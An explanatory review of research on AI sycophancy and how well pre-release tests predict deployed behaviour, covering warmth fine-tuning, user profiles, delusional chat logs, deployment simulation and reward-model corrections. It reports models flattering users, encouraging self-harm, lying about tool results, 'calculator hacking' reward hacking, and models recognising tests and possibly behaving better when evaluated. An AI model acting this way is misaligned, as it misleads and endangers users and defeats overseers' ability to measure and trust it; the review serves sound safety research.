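*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) tested whether making a model friendlier makes it less accurate. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 answers from real ChatGPT conversations in a warmer style, with more empathy and validating language but the same content. They then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten answers: GPT-4o, Qwen-32b, Mistral-Small, Llama-8b and Llama-70b. The test questions covered trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine, and all had verifiable answers.

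On plain questions, the warm models' error rate was on average 7.4 percentage points higher than the original models'. The increase was largest for medicine (8.6 points) and smallest for trivia (4.9). The paper's abstract reports increases of 10 to 30 points, above the average for every test, so that range presumably describes the worst combinations of model, test and message.

The gap in error rate between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the user's message expressed sadness. Anger and happiness made no significant difference, and the gap shrank to 5.2 points when the user expressed admiration or deference towards the model. Ibrahim and colleagues also added wrong beliefs to the questions, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." Both versions of each model made more errors on these questions, but the warm version's error rate was 11 points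 higher than the original's. When a message contained both a wrong belief and an emotion, the gap was 12.1 points.

Three of the models also went through the same training with answers rewritten in a cold style, meaning direct, concise and unemotional. Their error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower. This is good evidence that the warm style, rather than fine-tuning in general, caused the errors. The warm models' shorter answers explain little of the gap, which was still 7.0 points after adjusting for length.

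One weakness is that GPT-4o may have softened some corrections while making the answers warmer, in which case the models learned directly from them. The researchers compared only 50 rewritten answers with the originals. The cold control can't rule this out, because making an answer colder is unlikely to soften its corrections. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* showed with rewritten comments that a kind tone doesn't have to change the verdict.

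The warm models did about as well as the originals on MMLU (exam questions) and GSM8K (school maths), except that Llama-8b lost 8.6 points on MMLU. They also refused harmful requests about as often. A developer who relied on these three tests would have seen little wrong with four of the five models. But the trivia and medical questions also come from popular benchmarks, and the warm models were less accurate on those even when the prompts had no emotional content. Whether a developer notices the fault therefore depends on which benchmarks they run, and even the ones that reveal it would understate how much worse the model does with a sad user.

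Ibrahim and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning, with no human raters, reward model or reinforcement learning. Their experiment shows that RLHF isn't necessary for this fault, but not how much RLHF contributes to it. RLHF could have a similar effect if raters prefer warm answers and training on their preferences makes the policy warmer. The five models had already been trained as assistants, so the link between warmth and agreement may have come from human writing, earlier preference training or both.

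Changing the instructions can be enough to cause the problem. When the researchers used a system prompt to ask three of the original models to be warm, accuracy on questions that included a user's wrong belief fell by up to 14 points for Qwen-32b and 12 for Llama-70b. These effects were generally smaller and less consistent than those of fine-tuning.

### What the assistant knows about the user

Many assistants put a stored profile of the user, or parts of earlier conversations, before each new message. Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta tested how this affects 14 models. They used 3,298 messages, each written for an invented person and designed to get the model to agree with a claim. Each model answered every message with and without the added context, and the team's grader flagged unwarranted agreement.

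| Context before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement (points) |
|---|---|
| The user's own profile | +6.97 |
| Someone else's profile | Little change |
| A long conversation about maths, science and coding | −1.45 |
| A long personal conversation, without a profile | +1.70 to +2.55 |
| The user's own profile, then the long technical conversation | +2.42 |
| The user's own profile, then a long conversation with the same user | +3.53 |

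The profile was one paragraph long, and the long conversations ran to 32,000 tokens. Someone else's profile had little effect, so the increase depends on the profile matching the user. The effect was weaker when a long conversation separated the profile from the message.

Every model agreed inappropriately more often when it had the user's profile, but the increase ranged from 0.3 percentage points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Without any added context, the models' rates already ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%. The choice of model can therefore affect the rate far more than whether the model has a profile.

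Without a profile, models agreed inappropriately 34.2% of the time on average when the message suggested that the user didn't want to hear disagreement, compared with 14.0% when the user seemed open to it. The average effect of a profile was almost the same whether the stakes for the user were high (6.99 points) or medium (6.94 points).

This experiment used invented people and messages written to provoke agreement, so its rates don't apply to ordinary use. Real profiles may also contain less useful information. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) used real conversations instead. Over two weeks, 38 students at US colleges made an average of 90 everyday requests each to the researchers' chatbot.

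The researchers then gave five models ten stories about personal conflicts, each ending with a question such as "Was I wrong?". The stories came from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer at fault. An answer counted as sycophantic only if it didn't suggest that the user had done something wrong. The models received either no context, a student's conversations, a memory profile drawn from those conversations, or unrelated conversations of similar length.

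| | Sycophantic answers without context | Change with memory profile (points) | Change with the student's conversations | Change with unrelated conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +45 | +12 | +9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +33 | +2 | No increase reported |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +16 | +4 | +5 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | Not significant | +25 | +15 |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant | No increase reported |

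For the first three models, a short profile had a much larger effect than the full conversations it was drawn from. The profile contained no information that the conversations lacked, so knowledge about the user can't fully explain the difference. The profile also came with an instruction to personalise the answer, and Jain and colleagues suggest that this instruction may matter more than the user's history. Testing the same profile without the instruction would help separate their effects.

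Unrelated text made three of Jain's models more sycophantic but slightly reduced inappropriate agreement in Meta's experiment. The two teams used different models, questions and filler conversations, any of which could explain the difference. Llama 4 Scout's figures are also less certain than the others, because it responded to many of the long contexts with gibberish and the researchers had to exclude 38% of the students' conversations and 55% of the unrelated ones.

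Jain and colleagues also looked for a subtler kind of mirroring by asking Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini to explain a policy on topics such as immigration and taxes. The students rated how closely each explanation matched their own politics. Giving the models the student's conversations made no significant difference on average, but the explanations came closer to the student's views when the model could accurately infer those views from the conversations. Explanations from a model with a very accurate picture of the student scored about a quarter to half a point higher on a four-point scale than those from a model that had inferred nothing.

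Both teams changed only the text the models received. Their results show that the same model can be much more or less sycophantic depending on the information it has about the user, but they don't show whether RLHF caused the sycophancy.

### Advice about personal conflicts

Conflicts with other people are hard to turn into benchmark questions because they seldom have one correct answer. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used people's judgements as the standard instead. The 11 models it tested, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other developers, affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did.

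This figure appears to be a difference in percentage points. On general requests for advice, people endorsed the asker's action 39% of the time and the models did so about 87% of the time, a difference of 48 points. On 2,000 Reddit posts where the forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time. On statements describing potentially harmful acts, such as lying about having sent some documents, they did so 47% of the time.

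The rates for general advice and harmful acts leave out answers that took no clear side. For a typical model, the rates cover only 885 of 3,027 requests for advice and 1,432 of 6,560 statements about harmful acts. When models take a side on a request for advice, they usually endorse the user, but they often don't take one. The Reddit result doesn't depend on this exclusion, and the researchers found similar results when they used crowdworkers' judgements as the standard instead of the forum's.

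Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States to test how such answers affect the people who receive them. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a conflict where Reddit users had judged them to be wrong, then read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, they recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a sycophantic or critical chatbot for eight rounds. The table gives the difference the sycophantic version made, in points on a seven-point scale.

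| | Imagined conflict, with varied tone | Imagined conflict, with varied source | Real conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rating of the answer's quality | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Willingness to use the same source again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

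After talking to the sycophantic chatbot in the live chats, participants were about 10% less willing to repair the relationship by apologising, taking steps to improve the situation or changing their own behaviour. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsement. One possible reason is that the sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view.

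The effects on belief and willingness to repair were similar whether the reply was warm or neutral in tone, and whether participants thought it came from a person or an AI. Participants trusted an AI's advice less than a person's, but it still influenced them.

These experiments compared endorsement with criticism and included no neutral reply, so the difference could come from endorsement making people more stubborn, criticism making them more conciliatory, or both. Cheng and colleagues found that participants often took neutral replies as approval, which makes a fair baseline hard to design. In the live chats, nobody independently judged who was at fault. Some participants may have been right, and it isn't clearly harmful if they became less willing to apologise. The experiments also measured people's intentions shortly afterwards, but didn't track what they went on to do.

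### How approval feeds back into training

Participants in all three experiments rated sycophantic answers as better and had more trust in their competence and honesty. Some described the sycophantic chatbot as "objective" or "fair". If a developer uses such ratings as preference data, RLHF can make sycophantic answers more common. Choosing between versions by how often users return can have a similar effect, and OpenAI reportedly did this with the GPT-4o update.

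When people ask a model for advice about a conflict, they rate the advice before its consequences appear, as in Liang and colleagues' simulated shop. The advice also affects the other person in the conflict, who doesn't get to rate it.

Cheng and colleagues think this process has probably already made models more sycophantic, but they didn't test this by training a model on their participants' ratings. Their evidence supports the first step, that users reward endorsement. The case for the effect on training rests on theory and other experiments.

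Participants' ratings showed the weakest preference for sycophantic answers when they discussed their own conflicts, at 0.46 points compared with 0.64 and 0.90 for imagined conflicts. If a personal stake were the main cause of sycophancy, the preference should have been strongest there. This is only weak evidence against John Schulman's conjecture that sycophancy arises when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer, because the live chats differed from the imagined cases in many ways and no outsider rated the same answers.

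### Very long conversations

The most serious cases on record developed over thousands of messages. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Mehta and colleagues (2026) collected the chat histories of 19 people who reported psychological harm from using a chatbot, a total of 391,562 messages, mostly from conversations with GPT-4o. Some users came to believe they had discovered new physics, and others that the chatbot was conscious. One user died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

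The researchers defined 28 kinds of message and had a language model label the whole collection. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages showed at least one sign of sycophancy. In 37.5% of their messages, the chatbots gave the user or the user's ideas grand significance, and in 21.2% they presented themselves as sentient. The 70% figure includes messages that merely summarised what the user had said, which is also common in harmless conversations, so it is less striking than it sounds. The model's labels matched the majority view of human annotators only 77.9% of the time.

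The chatbots responded inconsistently to users in crisis. Two researchers manually checked 69 messages about suicide or self-harm. The chatbots responded by discouraging the user or pointing to outside help in 56.4% of cases, and by encouraging or assisting self-harm in 9.9%. After 82 messages about violence towards others, they discouraged violence in 16.7% of cases and encouraged it in 33.3%.

Conversations lasted more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest as after other messages at a similar point. Someone already attached to a chatbot is likely both to express affection and to continue the conversation, so the romantic messages may not have kept people talking.

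These results also can't show how often chatbots contribute to delusions. Many of the users came from a support group for people harmed by chatbots, and the researchers excluded histories without signs of delusion. They had no comparison group of people who talked to a chatbot just as much but weren't harmed. The logs are strong evidence that such conversations happen and useful evidence about what they contain.

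Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) later tested the effect of length more directly in *DelusionEval*. They took 589 excerpts from 18 of these users' histories and had newer models write the chatbot's next reply, then added earlier messages from the same conversation to see whether the reply changed. With 350 extra messages, the rate at which the models failed to discourage self-harm when a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%.

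Part of this effect could come from the content of the extra messages, since a model may continue in the same style after many delusional replies. After adjusting for how often the earlier replies showed the same behaviour, the researchers still found that 100 extra messages made delusional replies about 4 points more common and replies that expressed a personal bond with the user about 6 points more common. Sycophancy didn't change detectably.

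The newer models generally did better than the chatbots in the original conversations. On the same excerpts, GPT-5.4 gave delusional replies 15.6% of the time and GPT-4o 50.3%. But newer or larger models weren't better on every measure. The original chatbots had written most of the conversation in each test, so the experiment measures how a model continues a conversation that has already gone wrong, but not how often it would have let the conversation reach that point.

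### How common are these faults?

Estimating how common a fault is requires a representative sample of real conversations. Ibrahim's and Meta's experiments can't provide this because the researchers wrote the messages or added the emotions themselves. Jain and colleagues used real histories, but combined them with ten stories chosen because the writer was at fault. Cheng's 11-model comparison estimates how often models endorse users on particular collections of questions, but people may ask chatbots a different mix. All four can show that a condition changes behaviour, but its overall effect on users also depends on how often it occurs.

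For *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), Anthropic sampled 1 million conversations from March and April 2026 and kept one per user, leaving about 639,000. Such a sample is suited to estimating how often a fault occurs. An automatic classifier then identified the conversations in which people sought personal guidance. According to the passage Willison (2026) quotes, Claude was sycophantic in 9% of these conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. A test that covered guidance topics in proportion to their use would mostly reflect the topics where Claude does better.

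The classifier checked for signs such as unearned praise or unwillingness to push back. It had only the user's account of events, so it could easily miss cases where Claude supported someone who had left out the other side. Anthropic was also assessing its own product, although it had little to gain from publishing a rate as high as 38%.

More severe outcomes are much rarer. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) estimates that 0.076% of conversations with Claude had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, and finds evidence of actual distortion in 0.048%. For a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, the second rate would mean 48,000 cases daily. Its 95% confidence interval is narrow, from 0.045% to 0.052%, but covers only sampling uncertainty. Labelling errors can matter more at rates this low. A classifier that wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 2,000 would produce about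 as many cases as the study found.

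## Can tests predict behaviour in deployment?

Tests that use real conversations instead of invented questions can predict the rates of many faults in deployment. OpenAI has tried this by having unreleased models answer messages that users had already sent to older ones. Its forecasts were typically off by a factor of about 1.5, though one was off by a factor of 21. The study didn't track sycophancy, so it doesn't show how accurately this method would predict it.

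### Replaying real conversations

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe a method called deployment simulation in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations and cut each one off after a user's message, removing the old model's reply. The candidate for release then reads the earlier conversation and writes a new reply. A language model grades the new replies for known faults, and a separate audit looks for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.

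The forecast is the share of new replies with a given fault. For example, if 20 of 100,000 contain harassment, the forecast is 20 per 100,000. The researchers freeze the forecasts and the grader's instructions, then apply the same grader to the model's real replies after release.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four releases from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. All came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The study excluded business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attached files, and covered only the "Thinking" versions, which reason before they answer. For GPT-5.4, it tracked 20 categories of fault, from hateful content to inventing a tool's results.

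### How accurate were the forecasts?

Williams and colleagues first compared the simulation with the difficult prompts in OpenAI's system cards, which are real messages that had led earlier models to misbehave. Across three releases, 13 of the rates that both methods covered changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of change for 12 of these, and the difficult prompts did so for 7.

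Three of the six misses on difficult prompts concerned extremist content. No model had failed any of those prompts, so the scores couldn't change. Without these cases, the result is 9 out of 10 against 7 out of 10, a much smaller lead.

Forecast and realised rates correlated at 0.91 on a log scale, which compares ratios instead of differences. This mostly shows that the simulation can separate common faults from rare ones. GPT-5.4's realised rates ranged from 2 to 322 per 100,000 replies, so many forecasts could be off by a factor of two and still correlate strongly with the outcomes.

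A developer could also just assume that the new model will have the same faults as the old one. The researchers had registered in advance a prediction that the simulation would beat this assumption, and it did not. They scored each forecast rate $p$ by how improbable it made the outcome, where $K$ of $N$ real replies had the fault:

$$L(p) = -\frac{1}{N}\Big[K \ln p + (N-K)\ln(1-p)\Big].$$

A lower score is better. The simulation had the lower score in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average was slightly worse (p = 0.66). Under this formula, being wrong by a given factor raises the score more when the fault is common, so a few categories largely decided the result. The table gives rates per 100,000 replies for three of those categories and for three others relevant to sycophancy.

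| | GPT-5.2's rate (forecast if nothing changes) | Simulation's forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's realised rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Reinforcing delusional or manic beliefs | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |

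The simulation correctly forecast that GPT-5.4 would lie about its tools three times as often as GPT-5.2. But its forecasts for fabricated facts and calculator hacking were much less accurate than assuming no change, and together these two errors outweighed that success.

The simulation did better where rates changed a lot. It predicted the new rate more closely than the old rate did in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in only 3 of the other 9. However, a developer doesn't know before release which categories will change that much.

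The timing also weakens the evidence. The researchers registered their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The March forecasts did not significantly beat either the old rates (p = 0.64) or the difficult prompts (p = 0.13). The final comparison with the difficult prompts gives p = 0.047, but it includes a correction made after the team had seen the outcomes, so Williams and colleagues don't treat it as confirmation.

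OpenAI has started to publish forecasts of this kind, which lets outsiders compare them with later results. In the system card for GPT-5.4, OpenAI estimated that 99.9534% of the model's replies would comply with its harassment policy, or about 47 violations per 100,000 replies. Williams and colleagues later measured 63 per 100,000. OpenAI published similar estimates for GPT-5.5.

### Calculator hacking

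Calculator hacking means that a model uses its web browser to do a sum while behaving as though it had searched for information. OpenAI classes it as reward hacking, which means earning a reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1. The researchers later found the problem by running their audit on a simulated deployment of that model, so an audit before release could have revealed it. This is encouraging, but it is only one case, and the fault was fairly common.

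The simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2. A developer relying on the forecast would have thought the habit had almost disappeared, when it had become three times as common as in GPT-5.2.

To find out why, the researchers also had GPT-5.4 answer conversations from its own deployment. This splits the error into two parts:

$$\frac{\text{forecast}}{\text{realised rate}} = \frac{\text{replay of GPT-5.2's conversations}}{\text{replay of GPT-5.4's conversations}} \times \frac{\text{replay of GPT-5.4's conversations}}{\text{realised rate}}.$$

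GPT-5.4 wrote the replies in every term. The first ratio measures the effect of using conversations from an older model's users. The second measures how far the replay differs from the live product, because both of its terms use the same model and conversations. This difference between the replay and the live product caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfectly realistic replay, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

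Williams and colleagues suspect that the main problem was software that generated replies differently from the live product, which they say they have since fixed. Tool responses are harder to reproduce, because a web page or a file may have changed since the original conversation, but the researchers can have another language model imitate them. In a test on coding tasks, a judge asked to pick the real record over a simulated one chose the wrong one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers had to give the imitating model the original conversation and a copy of the code, among other things.

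### Sycophancy was not among the categories

Sycophancy is not one of the 20 categories, but the last three in the table above are the closest to it: presenting uncertain information as certain, encouraging unhealthy dependence on the assistant, and reinforcing delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs. GPT-5.2's rate was a better forecast than the simulation for all three, though only slightly better for the last two. The rate of encouraging unhealthy dependence rose by a factor of 2.5, which neither forecast predicted.

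In forecasting sycophancy, grading it reliably is harder than finding enough cases. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a post about the study, puts the method's limit at about one case in 200,000 messages. Sycophancy was far more common than that in Anthropic's sample of guidance conversations.

Williams and colleagues also didn't count ChatGPT's goblin metaphors, which were spreading in the same months. They name calculator hacking as the only significant new misalignment they knew of in ChatGPT traffic. Their audit looked for misaligned behaviour, and a playful metaphor is arguably not misaligned. OpenAI notes that the method could estimate any property of a model's replies, which would include goblin metaphors and flattery.

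### Can a model tell that it is being tested?

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the test will underestimate its faults. Replaying real conversations reduces this risk because the messages come from people who weren't testing the model.

Williams and colleagues measured GPT-5.2's awareness of being evaluated in three ways. They asked a separate copy of the model whether a finished conversation came from a test. They also searched the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, for statements that someone was testing its alignment and for any reasoning about how its work would be graded or overseen.

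| | Real traffic | Simulation | Tests of ability | Tests of alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identified as a test when asked | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9–100% | Almost 100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 0% | 1.2–26.8% |
| Reasoning considers grading or oversight | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.8–29.1% | 61.9–76.0% |

The model easily recognised traditional tests, mostly from their format, such as an exam-style question. When it mistook real traffic for a test, the conversation was usually a school assignment or a user trying out the model's abilities. A reply in the online discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* suggests that test awareness was lower in the simulation than in real traffic because tool errors can make a model suspicious. That would be another sign that the replay differs from the live product.

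A model can recognise a test without acting on that knowledge, but OpenAI reported in March 2026 that awareness had already influenced the results of some alignment tests. Awareness can also grow during training. In a talk, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a researcher describes one reinforcement-learning run in which it rose from 2% at an early stage to 20.6% at a late one.

Newer models show more awareness of being tested. OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff with GPT-6 Astra and found signs of this awareness in the model's reasoning in 9.6% of them, compared with 2.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate in the original traffic was 0.76%, although several models had produced that traffic. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, 53% fewer than Sol's 73. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had shown awareness, Astra still received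 about 57% fewer flags, so stated awareness doesn't explain its better result.

Outside testers were more cautious about Astra. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra stated awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples at one reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. Partly for this reason, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment. The UK AI Security Institute found that Astra often considered whether its surroundings were simulated, but couldn't yet tell how much this affected the model's behaviour.

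Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 stated awareness of being tested significantly more often than earlier models and that its internal activity largely distinguished tests from real use. The effects on its behaviour have so far been modest. Counts of such statements can underestimate awareness. In a passage Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*, Anthropic says the model could often tell tests from real use without mentioning it. Two measures can also give conflicting results for the same model, as *Claude Opus 4.8*, a commentary on that model's system card, reports.

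Most of these measurements come from tests of deception, sabotage or coding. They don't show whether a model flatters people less when it suspects it is being tested. A tester could find out by putting the same mistaken claim in an exam-style prompt and in an ordinary conversation, then comparing how often the model agrees with it in each.

### What outsiders can do with public conversations

Researchers outside a company can't replay its private conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of a million chats from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to ChatGPT in return for letting the collectors publish their conversations. Williams and colleagues had three models answer 100,000 of these chats. Forecasts based on their answers were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private data. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted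 which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended this to five OpenAI models. Most forecasts fell within a factor of 11 of the actual rate, which is close enough to tell a common fault from a rare one but not to detect a moderate increase. The errors were about 37 times as large in the six categories most closely tied to tools and longer tasks, which rarely appear in the old chats.

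Outsiders also usually can't read a model's full chain of thought. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error on misalignment categories only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but roughly tripled the error for concealed uncertainty. Concealed uncertainty is close to poor calibration, and a grader can't easily detect it in a confident answer without seeing the reasoning.

WildChat has other drawbacks for studying sycophancy. About two-thirds of the sampled chats contain only one or two user messages. People who agree to publish their conversations may also avoid personal matters, which are among the topics on which assistants flatter most.

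Public chats let outsiders compare companies. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four developers answer 10,000 prompts and used GPT-5.4 to flag misaligned responses. Eleven of the models also appeared in published results from Petri, Anthropic's tool for provoking misbehaviour in invented conversations, and the two rankings of those models were almost identical (a rank correlation of 0.97). GPT-5.4 could have favoured other OpenAI models. Switching to another judge barely changed the ranking, but that judge was also from OpenAI.

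### What a single reply leaves out

Each simulated conversation stops after one new reply, so it can't show how the user would respond to that reply. The earlier messages also reflect the old model's behaviour. If the old model has already corrected a user's mistake, the user may have accepted the correction before the new model replies. A replay could then make a sycophantic model look better than it is. Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement in early experiments with several replies, but those experiments concerned the faults they were tracking.

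Some faults appear only over several messages. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, had language models search past ChatGPT conversations for users whose mood got worse, then look for what the assistant had done wrong. These conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain violations of OpenAI's rules. In one, the assistant ended eight replies in a row with the same unnecessary question, which would look harmless in any single reply. In another, the assistant wrote code that deleted the user's data, and the mistake became clear only when the user ran the code and complained.

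But like an A/B test based on approval, this search would miss flattery that pleases users, unless the flattery later led to a bad result and the user came back to report it.

Developers can fill part of this gap with other tests. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 system card describes offline tests built from very long conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved, and measurements on live traffic. Live measurements can capture how people change their behaviour in response to a model, but only after some users have been exposed to its faults.

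### Tests built for sycophancy

ELEPHANT, a benchmark that Cheng and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, measures what they call social sycophancy, which is protecting a user's self-image more than another person would. For example, a model might validate the user's feelings or accept the assumptions behind their question. Across 11 models, answers protected the user's self-image 45 percentage points more often than human answers did.

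ELEPHANT also presents moral conflicts from each side. In 48% of cases, the models told both people that they weren't at fault. Testing both sides avoids much of the difficulty of deciding who is right, because a model that supports both people is inconsistent unless neither did anything wrong. But like other benchmarks, ELEPHANT uses a fixed set of prompts, so its scores don't measure how often models are sycophantic with real users. In principle, researchers could estimate that rate by applying similar graders to replayed conversations.

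Developers' system cards cover sycophancy unevenly. Anthropic included it in its alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.5. In June 2026 it said Claude Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but gave slightly more "wet blanket" responses, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising. A test that only counted agreement would not have detected the second change. OpenAI published sycophancy scores for GPT-5, but the alignment section of its GPT-6 Astra card has none. Each company compares its models with its own earlier ones, so readers can't use these results to rank different companies' assistants.

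The GPT-5 results allow a rough check of whether a sycophancy test predicts real behaviour. Sycophancy fell by similar proportions on fixed prompts and in early live traffic, so the test predicted the direction of the change and roughly its size. But this was one large improvement that OpenAI had deliberately trained for, and the live measurements were preliminary. Catching an accidental increase before release, as OpenAI needed to do in April 2025, could be harder.

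## Can the bias be trained away?

Developers can train a model to reduce a bias they can measure, but it is much harder to show that no other fault has replaced it. OpenAI reduced sycophancy in GPT-5 by scoring responses for sycophancy and using the scores as a training reward. Claude Sonnet 5 was less sycophantic than its predecessor but gave slightly more discouraging answers. Developers can also correct the reward model's scores, change how the judge works, or teach the model general principles.

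### A penalty on agreement

The most direct correction takes points off any answer that endorses a user's false belief. Shapira and colleagues worked out the smallest penalty that stops training from making endorsement more common. They consider every policy that endorses false beliefs no more often than the starting model, and choose the one closest to the result of ordinary RLHF. A developer can reach that policy by running RLHF with a corrected reward on prompts that contain a false belief:

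$$r_{\text{corr}}(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda A(x,y), \qquad \lambda = \max\Big\{0,\ \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}\Big\}.$$

Here $A$ is 1 if the answer endorses the belief and 0 if it doesn't. As before, $m_1$ is the average weight $e^{\beta r}$ of the starting model's endorsing answers, and $m_0$ is the average weight of its correcting answers.

If every endorsing answer scores 0.405 too high, the penalty is 0.405 at any optimisation strength. With this penalty, a model that starts at 30% endorsement stays at 30% instead of rising to 96% at β = 10. A larger penalty would lower the rate below 30%, but would also move the model further from the ordinary RLHF result.

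When scores vary, the penalty depends on how hard the developer trains. Suppose again that correcting answers score 1, while 90% of endorsing answers score 0 and 10% score 3. The formula gives no penalty at β = 0.5 and a penalty of 0.86 at β = 2. Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would be impractical, so Shapira and colleagues suggest using a single penalty for all false beliefs. A single penalty keeps the average rate of endorsement steady, though the rate can still rise on some prompts and fall on others.

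The method needs a reliable detector of agreement, which could be a language model, a small classifier or a probe of the model's internal activity. It also needs a way to determine when the user is wrong. Shapira and colleagues warn that users often imply their beliefs rather than state them and that mild endorsement can look like neutrality, so any detector will make mistakes that training can exploit.

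Suppose the detector misses a fifth of the endorsing answers in the 30% example. If the answers it catches receive a penalty of 0.405, endorsement rises only to 32% at β = 1, but to 84% at β = 10. At β = 10, most endorsing answers are ones the detector misses, so even an unlimited penalty on the ones it catches would leave endorsement at 83%.

Shapira and colleagues haven't trained a model with their penalty. They cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman that subtracted a sycophancy score from the reward in best-of-N sampling. With one reward model, feedback on poems became more sycophantic as N grew, and the correction reversed this trend. With another, sycophancy already fell as N grew, and the correction lowered it further. But Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, note that the experiment didn't measure whether the selected answers were otherwise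 as good.

### Removing a direction from the reward model

Fein and colleagues correct the reward model from the inside. To find the direction for hedging, they give the reward model pairs of answers that differ only in whether they hedge. They record the list of numbers that represents each answer just before the model scores it. The average for the hedged answers minus the average for the others, scaled to length 1, gives the direction $p$. They then subtract the part of each answer's representation $h$ that lies along it:

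$$h' = h - \alpha\,(p \cdot h)\,p.$$

Setting α = 1 completely removes the representation's component along the hedging direction. For example, if the representation were (3, 4) and the hedging direction were (1, 0), the corrected representation would be (0, 4), and the first number could no longer affect the score.

Fein and colleagues found in their audit that this works well for hedging but poorly for sycophancy. After the hedging correction, all five reward models favoured unhedged answers on questions they ranked correctly and hedged answers on questions they got wrong, as a well-calibrated model should.

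The right strength varies between reward models. For explicit confidence labels, α = 1 raised the correlation between Skywork-Qwen-8B's preferred label and its accuracy from 0.18 to 0.39. The same setting lowered Skywork-Llama-8B's correlation from 0.35 to 0.13, and α = 1.5 reduced both to about zero.

Fein and colleagues also used the length correction in best-of-64 sampling. On AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended requests, it improved the selected answers for four of the five reward models in a length-adjusted comparison. The corrected version of AllenAI's model won only 46.2% of comparisons with the original. They didn't train a language model against the corrected rewards, and such training could have changed its answers in ways that selection doesn't.

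### When one bias replaces another

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues tested the effect of a length penalty by training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with a Skywork reward model. Their algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), draws several answers to each prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. The penalty took off λ points for every 100 tokens, so at λ = 8 a 200-token answer lost 16 points. The table shows averages over four training runs at each setting. TriviaQA consists of open factual questions.

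| | Before training | No penalty | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Calibration error (points) | 26 | 25 | 30 | 41 |
| AUC of stated confidence | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

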